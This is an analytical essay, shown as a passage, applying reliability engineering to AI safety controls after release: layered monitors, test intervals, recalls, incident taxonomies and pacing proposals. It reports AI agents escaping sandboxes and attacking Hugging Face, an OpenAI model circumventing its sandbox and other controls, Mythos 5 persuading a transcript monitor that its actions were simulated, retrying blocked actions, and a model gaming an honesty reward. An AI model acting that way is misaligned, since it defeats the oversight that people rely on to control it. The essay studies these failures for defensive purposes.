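Real failures often end at one of these steps. The people who reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview without permission did not use it for hacking, so no dangerous demand followed. A group in Yemen got past some of Claude's safeguards, but the group's guided rocket appears to have failed its test. During the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, a software maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, and PyPI intervened only after other systems had installed it.

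The more people use a system, the less its safety can depend on a lack of demands. Lundteigen and Rausand's method is for safety systems that face less than one demand a year. Where demands are frequent, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. Vatn (2022) explains in *TPK4120*, a lecture summary on safety systems, that when demands are frequent, one will probably arrive after a failure before anyone can make the plant safe.

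A popular chatbot faces demands all the time. According to OpenAI's 2025 figures, 0.15% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 4,500 people an hour. If the safeguard for those conversations lapses, P(D) does almost nothing to reduce the risk. By contrast, an internal tool with 50 users might run for months without one of its controls before anything dangerous comes up.

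### Layers that miss the same cases

Developers use several layers because their miss rates should multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause that defeats all three at once, such as a language that none of them handles well. The shared cause lets through 1% of requests, and each layer misses another 9% for reasons of its own:

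0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1%.

Joint failure is now about eleven times as likely, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of that probability. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would only lower the probability of joint failure to about 1.0%. Halving the probability of the shared cause would lower it to about 0.6% without adding a layer.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the standard model, which Vatn sets out, a fraction β (beta) of a component's failures also disables its duplicates, and the engineer adds the shared and independent parts together. The shared part easily dominates. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a system works as long as two of its three components do. With a β of 10%, common causes account for about 87% of the probability that the system is down when needed. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which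 draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that a spare is not necessarily independent. It recommends building barriers that rely on different measurements, technologies or power sources.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI models safe. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and 10% if they always fail together. They compared seven methods and tentatively concluded that many of them would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical, so it does not establish where real systems lie between those two extremes.

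Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested controls that check an agent's actions before they run, using 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a control should have blocked. One control was a fixed set of 174 text-matching rules, and four language models acted as judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
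| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of these judges missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. Under a stricter count, which did not treat passing an action to a human reviewer as stopping it, any two judges were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers. The rules combined with one judge were equivalent to about two independent layers.

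A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A company that compares products by their individual scores could easily pay for such an improvement.

Yang's results somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because the rules' developers had tuned or patched them using most of the test cases. On a separate set of outside cases, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, and pairing them with a judge gave a result about midway between what fully shared and fully independent misses would produce. Yang also could not tell how much the judges resembled one another and how much some actions were hard for anyone to recognise.

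Human programmers show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Other researchers later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in failures. The paper also cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. If so, using one leading model to check another may add less protection than their individual scores suggest.

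### A monitor that accepted the model's reasoning

The clearest real case of a shared cause comes from Anthropic. After Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic ran several of its monitors on transcripts of three incidents to see which would have caught the break-ins.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers (share of turns flagged) | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
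| Auto mode (share of actions blocked) | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor (share of actions flagged) | About 1% | About 50% | Incident flagged |

The hacking classifiers would have ended all three runs, because one flagged turn closes a session. Auto mode, which lets an agent continue after a block, did badly on the research model, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode had instructions not to block. Anthropic leaves both out of its hacking tests because they would flag much of the intended work.

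The offline monitor is a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that reads transcripts afterwards, and a second filter follows it. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. The model's own restraint and the monitor had therefore both failed because of the same faulty argument.

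Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not work in every case. The monitor flagged the research model's incident only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. The model's actions alone raised no alarm. A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises a flag. On these three transcripts, that would probably have caught everything, but with more false alarms.

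Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a sandbox, and reports that it reliably catches these incidents. That result is expected, since the company designed the monitor after seeing them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

During the incidents, there were few layers of control that a shared cause could have disabled. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

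### How long a control can be missing

A control can also be absent altogether without anyone knowing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a control fails silently once every two years on average, which is a rate λ of 0.5 a year. Its operator tests it every three months, so the interval τ is 0.25 years. A failure is about equally likely at any point between two tests and so lasts half the interval on average. The control is absent for this share of the time:

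λτ / 2 = 0.5 × 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

That is about three weeks a year. Weekly testing would cut it to about 0.5%, or less than two days a year. Vatn derives the formula as an approximation for small values of λτ, but the exact version also gives 6% here.

Repair time comes on top. If repairs take a month and the system stays in use meanwhile, the control is absent for another

λ × repair time = 0.5 × 1/12 ≈ 0.04, or 4% of the time.

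With weekly tests, repairs would account for about nine-tenths of the total, so testing more often would hardly help. The operator would do better to stop using the system during repairs. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a repair adds no risk if the equipment is in a safe state until the repair is finished. For an AI system, that means pausing it, or at least the function that the control protects.

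Shared causes and testing also interact. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of slides on the main international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a formula for two parallel channels. Its term for silent shared failures is

β × λ × (τ / 2 + repair time).

If a tenth of the failures in the example also disabled a second control, those shared failures alone would leave the system without either control about 1% of the time.

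The timing of tests matters too. If an operator tests two controls on the same day, the chance that each has failed peaks at the same time, just before the next tests. Vatn calculates that testing each control halfway through the other's interval makes it 38% less likely that both are down at once, without adding any tests.

Three months is not a pessimistic assumption. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its incidents.

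### Why the formulas fit AI poorly

Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have made only limited use of reliability engineering for frontier AI. Several assumptions behind reliability calculations don't hold for AI systems, and the most serious problem is that people look for gaps in the controls.

Attackers learn from refusals and can reuse or share whatever wording works, so the failure rate of safety layers, unlike a valve's chance of sticking, depends on who is sending the requests. Three layers that let through only 0.1% of dangerous requests on average may let through almost all of those sent by someone who has learned which ones work. Yang's measurements involved no such attacker, and the paper warns against assuming that its nearly independent layers would protect against one.

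An agent can have much the same effect without a malicious user. In a small number of replays, when auto mode blocked an action, Mythos 5 often tried a similar one in a slightly different form. It met further blocks, and Anthropic thinks auto mode would mostly have stopped it. But repeated attempts at one task are not independent, so auto mode's average block rate alone doesn't give the chance that it would stop them all.

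The formulas also assume that failures occur randomly at a steady rate. Vatn notes that the standard quantifies only random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out, and not systematic ones. Many failures of AI controls are systematic. When one valve in a plant sticks, the others usually still work, but a faulty update can weaken a chatbot's safeguards for every user on the same day. Failures also tend to cluster around updates and new uses, so an operator should test after every change as well as on a schedule.

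Tests of AI controls are also less conclusive than tests of mechanical ones. An operator can confirm that a valve closes by closing it, but running a thousand prompts through a filter shows only that it works on prompts like those. The filter can still fail on other kinds of prompts, however many tests it passes. If it does, the 6% in the example is a minimum.

Barrett and colleagues object to the approach more broadly. Traditional hazard analysis works best when investigators can trace an accident to a broken part, but a system that contains AI can cause harm while every part does what its designers intended. They prefer to model the people, software and AI together as a structure of commands and feedback, and to look for places where a command could be wrong, late or missing.

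These objections are strong enough that nobody should quote such a percentage as the real risk of an AI product, but the calculations are still useful for comparing options. For instance, they can show that a faster repair would help more than another test, or that a different kind of layer would help more than a third copy of the same one.

### When a finished system becomes more capable

P(C), the chance that the system can do the harm, can rise after release even if nobody changes the model's weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) names improvements to deployed models and risks that earlier testing missed as the two main sources of danger after release. The improvements it lists are software that turns a chatbot into an agent, external tools, and automated ways of finding better prompts.

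Tools help by supplying what the model lacks. A model on its own may write an attack program that contains a mistake. If it can run the program, it gets the error message and can correct the mistake. A search tool can supply missing facts.

More computing at run time helps by allowing longer reasoning or more attempts. GLM-5.3 built a browser exploit in about 12% of its attempts in Anthropic's tests. If attempts are independent, someone who can pay for ten has a 73% chance of at least one success:

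1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 0.73 (using the unrounded rate).

This works well for exploits because a failed attempt wastes little time or effort and a successful one is easy to recognise. It should help much less with laboratory work, where an attempt can take days and its failure may be hard to explain.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a company has run a model safely for a long time and then, at users' request, raises the number of prompts they can send per hour. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes become practical, and an opposition group uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The old limit had been working as a safety control, but the company did not know this when it raised the limit. The paper offers no measurements of such gains, but a company could plausibly lose a control this way.

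To keep its release tests valid, a developer would have to repeat them when tools, limits or prices change, as well as when the model changes. A refusal that fails one time in twelve matters little if the answers are useless, but much more once the same model can test and correct them.

### How OpenAI restored control of a research model

Recovery has up to six steps: detecting the failure, pausing the system, rolling back to an earlier version if that would help, repairing the fault, retesting, and restoring access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes almost the whole sequence in a case from limited internal use of a research model.

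The model was built for very long tasks and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one task, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It was working on a public contest whose entrants were supposed to publish their results, so it got around its sandbox and published. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around the control that blocked it.

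OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour, but the company noticed it because only some staff had access and their use was being monitored. It then paused access. The post doesn't mention a rollback. Pausing access to an experimental model was presumably enough, since staff could keep using older ones.

To restore control, OpenAI first turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this model to remember them kept its behaviour consistent with them for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had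 done.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. Stopping those processes may well be minor on a research machine, but it would not be minor on a server that customers depended on.

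OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no further serious circumvention and was adjusting the safeguards to interrupt less often.

This is a good model of how to recover, but the evidence has some weak points. OpenAI does not report how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught or missed. The model did not always repeat the unwanted action in the replays, so a replay without incident does not prove that the safeguard worked. A user also makes the final decision after an alarm, and people who see many approval requests tend to approve them with little scrutiny.

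The pause also could not undo everything. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published contest entry, but other entrants had already seen it, and a series of later record-setting entries built on its method. The method was a better way to train a small language model, and its spread hurt nobody. But if the model had published a password or a dangerous recipe, shutting it down would not have retrieved that information either.

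OpenAI published the account on July 20, the day its staff traced the Hugging Face attack to the company's own agents. The attack arose in a hacking test, while the repair covered staff use. This suggests that a repair in one part of a company can leave similar weaknesses open in another, but it does not show that the repair itself had failed.

### Rolling back and repairing the cause

A rollback works when the developer knows when the fault appeared and has kept a version from before then. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because a single update had introduced the fault. Anthropic says it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed from an earlier saved version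 and changed the training exercises. Rolling back is much easier before release, because no customer has built anything on the faulty version yet.

After the hacking incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Before resuming, it put the new sandbox monitor in place and gave outside testers a list of practices: confirming before every test that the environment is closed, checking that the task has a solution, and phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of statements that might be false. By August 31 the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some training exercises remained paused until staff could review them. Restoring access in stages keeps the riskiest uses off while others resume.

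People also have to believe the warnings. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use too long.

Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, consider it a mistake to fix only what triggered an accident, because an organisation that let several controls weaken will probably let others weaken too. They recommend regular audits for degraded controls and a formal check whenever someone changes the system. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet again within days of the company repairing their package server, which supports this view.

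### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has the best public records of finished AI products that needed correcting, because US law requires makers to report recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against the agency's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors.

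Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. At the end of the study, 59.3% were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. An open recall does not necessarily mean that faulty devices are still in use, but if even some are, the one-month repair time in the invented example is optimistic.

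*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat lower rate, with 43 of 903 devices recalled in data up to August 2024. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days. The most common reported problem among recalled devices was use in a way the maker had not expected, followed by software problems and wrong output. Testing a model alone before release would not reveal such unexpected use.

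Both studies link recalls to limited testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The pattern may partly reflect other differences between the devices, and the adjusted estimates are very uncertain.

Neither study counts injuries, and a recall can concern the hardware around the AI. Recalls affected 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device but only 2.1% of standalone software. The figures are therefore a rough guide to chatbots and agents, which have no comparable recall register.

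### Corrections after release and their obstacles

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that AI developers prepare "deployment corrections", ways to restrict a model after release that don't always involve shutting it down. They described five kinds, which act on different steps between failure and harm.

| Correction | Example | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an abuser, or admit only approved customers | Dangerous demands |
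| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Number and speed of attempts |
| Restrict features | Filter answers or shorten the context | Missed requests and capability |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications or limit tools | Capability and the size of the harm |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model from the market | All of these, for new requests |

The proposal, which borrows from how companies handle computer break-ins, has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Much of the work is in preparation, when a developer decides which signs should trigger a restriction, who has the authority to order it outside working hours, and what customers will use instead.

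Customers who depend on the system are probably the hardest obstacle. Shutting down a model can break the products that other companies have built on it, and in some industries people could die as a result. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such customers keep a fallback, such as an older model or human staff, and that contracts leave the developer free to restrict access. A developer could also keep a list of essential users, such as emergency services, who retain access when others lose it. But in one of the paper's scenarios, the company decides to cut off everyone because attackers could break into the trusted accounts.

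Harm can also happen faster than people can respond. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage before a committee can meet. Automatic triggers are faster, but if they fire too often, staff start to ignore them and customers leave. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as extra filtering, and a high one for shutdown.

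Competition also weakens the incentive to withdraw a model. A company that does so loses income and gets bad publicity, while a less careful rival may gain its customers. Withdrawal does not work on models whose weights are public.

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. Anthropic's same-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a government order is limited evidence for the same reason, since it came only three days after Fable 5's launch. It is still unknown how quickly a developer would withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies had relied on for a year.

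## How failures after release compare with other sources of AI risk

Maintaining safety controls takes staff and money that could go to other safety work. How much to devote to it depends partly on how much AI harm comes from failed controls rather than from design faults, deliberate misuse or future models. Nobody has measured this directly. Researchers have classified the ways AI can become dangerous and counted reported incidents, but none of the main classification schemes has a separate category for controls that worked at release and later stopped working.

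### Sorting risks by time and cause

Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy classifies dangerous AI systems by when and why they became dangerous. A system can become dangerous before or after deployment, because of someone's deliberate action, a mistake, the system's environment or the system itself. This gives eight combinations, four of them after deployment.

| Cause | Example after deployment |
|---|---|
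| On purpose | A hacker reverses a medical system's goal, so that it tries to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | A user gives a badly thought-out order, or the system misunderstands a spoken one |
| Environment | A cosmic ray flips the single bit in memory that keeps the system friendly |
| The system itself | A superhuman AI behaves well for years, passes every test and then takes over |

Some of these examples are still speculative, and Yampolskiy considered the cosmic ray very unlikely. Others resemble recent events. The "on purpose" group includes people who order a finished system to act against others, as many of the attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report did. Yampolskiy also warned that a group of AIs could be dangerous even if each one was safe alone. OpenAI's agents came close to this when they used a shared message board to organise their attack on Hugging Face,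 although many of them also misbehaved individually.

Yampolskiy judged deliberately malevolent AI to be the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because someone who builds or alters a system to do harm can include every other kind of fault in it. This argument addresses the worst possible outcome but not its likelihood. It also assumes that malicious people can obtain very capable systems, an assumption that open-weight releases make more realistic. However, the largest agent attack of 2026 had no malicious person behind it.

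The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of AI risks, uses an adapted version of this scheme, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. It still divides risks by time but splits the cause into two parts: whether a human or an AI caused the harm, and whether the harm was intentional. Each part has an "other" option for unclear cases, and the environment no longer has its own category.

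*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents in its March 2026 version and classifies 1,480 of them by what causes them and when they occur. It places 62% of these after deployment and 13% before it. The other 25% span both periods or have no clear timing. It attributes 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and the rest are unclear or due to both.

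These percentages describe what people have written about, so a risk that ten documents mention can count ten times. A remote risk also counts as much as a likely one, because Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity. They warn that too much attention to deployed systems could hide threats from development. They also acknowledge that dividing risks into before and after release fits modern AI poorly, because developers release, monitor and retrain models in a continuing cycle. Only 7% of the frameworks covered risks from several AI systems interacting, a kind of risk that the Hugging Face attack illustrated.

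### Why 97% of incidents come after deployment

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses, has MIT labels for 988 incidents. It puts 958 after deployment, 22 before and 8 under "other", so the share after deployment is

958 / 988 ≈ 97%.

The figure would be about as high if no control had ever failed, because a system that nobody uses has few chances to hurt anyone. It is therefore not strong evidence that systems mostly go wrong after they pass their tests.

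The label also records when the harm appeared, which may be long after the fault began. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of the same database for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy led to wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. The harm came after deployment, but the errors were in the software from the start, and nobody found them until a lawsuit forced an inspection.

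Many systems in the database had no control that could have failed. Some apps exist to make fake nude images of real people, and their developers have no reason to add a safeguard against that use. The 97% includes incidents involving these apps as well as incidents in which a chatbot's refusals weakened.

The labels are uncertain because a computer program assigned them, and the database lists its version of the scheme as provisional. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which also classifies incidents from this database, likewise places only 2% of them before deployment. But it tags 51% of its incidents as intentional, compared with 416 of 988 (42%) under the database's own labels. The timing result therefore seems stable, while the split between intentional and accidental harm depends more on which incidents a classifier covers and how it labels them.

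The database also depends on news reports, and failures inside a company seldom reach the press unless the company discloses them, so the 22 incidents before deployment are better evidence of what companies reveal than of what happens during development. The labels cover only 988 incidents, while Hoffmann counted more than 1,200 in the database by October 2025, so the labeled set probably leaves out the agent attacks of 2026.

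Whether those attacks happened before or after deployment depends on the definition of deployment. Under the definition used for the labels, a system is deployed once end users have it, not while only its developers do. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the attack counts as happening before deployment, even though it compromised another company's systems.

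### How reported harm comes about

Hoffmann sorts incidents by the mechanism that led to the harm, using six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. This comes closer to showing what role controls played.

| Mechanism | What happens | Where a control might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Nowhere, since the developer wants the result |
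| Misuse | A user turns a legitimate system to harmful ends | A safeguard missed the use or did not cover it |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone manipulates the system or its safeguards | The attacker got past a safeguard |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or gives biased results | Testing or monitoring missed the fault |
| Failure of human oversight | A person fails to correct the system | The person was the control |
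| Integration harm | The system works as intended but harms people in its setting | Usually nowhere |

In a random sample of 200 incidents, AI failure was the most common mechanism, accounting for 89. Another 48 involved either misuse or harm by design, but Hoffmann could not tell which, because outsiders often don't know what model an offender used. The distinction matters because a safeguard may have failed if the offender misused a commercial product, but not if the developer built the model for abuse.

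The 89 is not a count of failed controls either, because the category includes both systems that got worse and systems that never worked. Many of the examples are systems that never worked.

Human oversight can fail from the beginning too. ETS, a company that runs English tests, used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for someone else, and two staff members had to agree before ETS invalidated a result. The software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled thousands of visas based on the results. The staff review was a control on the software, but there is no sign that it ever worked well.

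*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 publicly reported incidents, all involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Each incident could be assigned more than one cause. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, false statements by a model to 56, weakness to manipulative prompts to 19 and failure of safety guardrails to 13.

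The last figure suggests that failed safeguards account for under 3% of the incidents, but it is probably too low. Companies need not publish problems with their guardrails, and Li and colleagues expect such problems to go underreported. Someone who reads a news story about a deepfake scam also can't usually tell whether the scammer got past a safeguard. If every malicious use had involved a bypass, and none of the incidents overlapped, the share would be

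(198 + 19 + 13) / 499 ≈ 46%.

That is an extreme assumption, because some of the tools never had an effective safeguard. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make fake nude images, it used an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. But a range from under 3% to 46% is too wide to show how failed safeguards rank against other causes. The category for guardrail failures also includes safety features that created a new problem, so even the 13 don't all involve a safeguard failing to block something.

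Their results show more clearly that most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as someone whose face appeared in a deepfake. These people can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product, so they depend on controls that someone else maintains.

### Three cases under four schemes

The schemes disagree most about failures that combine several causes. The table applies the schemes to a refusal that weakened during a long conversation, an open-weight model whose owner removed its refusals to use it in an attack, and the agents that left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face.

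| Scheme | Weakened refusal | Stripped open-weight model | Agents that left their sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | After deployment, by mistake | After deployment, on purpose | By mistake or from the system itself; time unclear |
| Slattery and colleagues | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, probably intentional, mostly before deployment |
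| Hoffmann | AI failure | Attack on an AI system and misuse | AI failure and failure of human oversight |
| Li and colleagues | Failure of safety guardrails | Malicious use | Failure of safety guardrails, at best |

The weakened refusal seems simple to classify only if the user meant no harm. If the user had kept pushing to get instructions for a weapon, the same weakness would count as "on purpose", "intentional", "misuse" and "malicious use". The developer would need to repair the same safeguard in either case, but the two conversations would fall into different categories in incident counts.

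The schemes classify the motive in the stripped-model case the same way, but they largely leave out the safety control. None of them records whether the owner removed good safeguards or the model had no effective ones to begin with. Hoffmann's scheme could even classify the case as harm by design, if the person who altered the model counts as its developer.

OpenAI's agents are the hardest case to classify. Yampolskiy describes the system's own contribution as self-modification, but the agents did not modify themselves. In the MIT scheme, a risk is intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal. "Intentional" fits the agents because their written reasoning shows that many knew their task did not cover Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. The timing label also differs between agents in the same attack, because about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers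 were already using.

The description should also include human oversight, because staff saw an alarm and let the run continue. A scheme that allows only one cause would omit either the agents' behaviour or the staff's decision, though both offered a chance to stop the attack.

### Frequent harm and possible catastrophe

Incident counts are a poor measure of severity because they count one fake photograph and thousands of cancelled visas as one incident each. Hoffmann describes COMPAS, a tool that scored US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among more than 18,000 people scored over two years, it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, but the database may record all of these cases as a single incident.

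Most recorded harm is serious for the people affected but limited in extent. The AI Incident Database labels 193 incidents as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation and 115 as unfair discrimination or misrepresentation. Of the 283 incidents in its wider group for malicious use, 277 involve fraud, disinformation or surveillance, which leaves about six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Li and colleagues found physical harm in 9 of their 499 incidents, including 5 in which someone died. They assumed the worst where the outcome was unclear, so these counts may include harm that did not occur.

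The records are also becoming outdated. If courts accept even some of the wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, the published counts of physical harm will look too low.

Catastrophic scenarios have no comparable record, but that doesn't make them unlikely, since the systems that could cause them may be very new or not yet exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay dates from September 2026, so 6 to 12 months later is March to September 2027.

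A rough calculation shows why people can accept the same incident counts and still set different priorities. Suppose that such an attack would cost $300 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. Its expected cost is

0.01 × $300 billion = $3 billion a year.

If the attack has a 1% chance of happening, frauds costing $10,000 each would have to happen 300,000 times a year to do as much expected damage. If the chance is 0.01%, 3,000 frauds are enough. We can reasonably estimate the number of frauds from past cases, but they give us almost no basis for choosing between 1% and 0.01%. The Hugging Face attack makes the scenario more credible because it shows hundreds of agents cooperating against a real company. But it did little economic damage, so we can't use it to measure directly what a stronger group could do.

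The frequency data also give some reason to doubt Yampolskiy's view that malice is the greatest danger. People often use AI maliciously, but most reported cases are scams and deepfakes. The incident that persuaded Amodei that development should slow down began with agents trying to pass a test. Malice may still prove worse, particularly in biology, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it will.

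### Which risks would remain without stronger models

It is often easier to judge whether a working control would have prevented a particular harm than how likely the harm was. Another useful question is whether the risk would remain if nobody built a stronger model than those of December 2026. The answers below are judgements, and the last two concern events that have not happened.

| Risk | Would a working control prevent it? | Would it remain without stronger models? |
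|---|---|---|
| Refusals that weaken in long conversations | Often | Yes |
| Open-weight models with their refusals removed | Not refusal training alone; filtering the training data might help | Yes, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Misuse through requests that look harmless | Only partly | Yes |
| Apps built to abuse people | No, because their developers want the result | Yes |
| Errors in tools that score or identify people | Sometimes, if reviewers can spot and overrule them | Yes |
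| Systems that work as intended but harm people | Rarely | Yes |
| Agents that break out during tests | Probably, in the cases of 2026 | Yes, at roughly the present level |
| A group of agents that takes over the internet | Possibly | Much less of it |
| A superhuman AI that hides its aims | Unclear, since it would pass the tests | No |

Better upkeep of controls would not prevent some harms from AI, because the fault lies in what a company asks the system to do. Starbucks, for example, used an algorithm to match staff shifts to the expected number of customers. According to Hoffmann, it worked as the company intended, and workers got unpredictable hours and incomes.

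Most of the harms on record do not require a very capable model. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a system's abilities, and many of the worst examples involve simple, single-purpose tools. That finding fits wrongful arrests and cancelled visas well, but it may not hold for agents, since a weak agent could not have broken into Hugging Face.

Even for agents, ability alone doesn't determine how much harm a model does. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5.1 did severe harm much less often than the older Claude Mythos 5, so training evidently makes a large difference. If a halt in development also stopped this kind of improvement, users would be left with worse-behaved models than they could have had.

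### Would slowing development remove the danger?

The table suggests that slowing the development of stronger models would reduce the most severe risks but leave most of the others in place. Copies of open-weight models with their safety controls removed would still circulate, and companies would still misconfigure their sandboxes. Existing models would also become more dangerous as people gave them better tools and more computing time. Even if a model and its controls stayed the same, doubling its use would roughly double the number of failures.

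Amodei makes a more careful claim. Under the September proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The essay calls for acting now because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what badly behaved agents can already do together.

Amodei also responds to an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying models for dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks another year or two of this research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

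The proposal has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the pace. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Having evaluators check whether a company follows its own safety practices and report incidents would help most with failures after release, and it doesn't depend on slowing anything. An evaluator at OpenAI might have objected when staff let the hacking test continue.

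It is unclear whether anyone would have had to act on the evaluators' warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. The objection about penalties is persuasive for failed controls in particular, because one alarm at OpenAI had already failed to stop the run, and another warning that no one could enforce might have achieved little.

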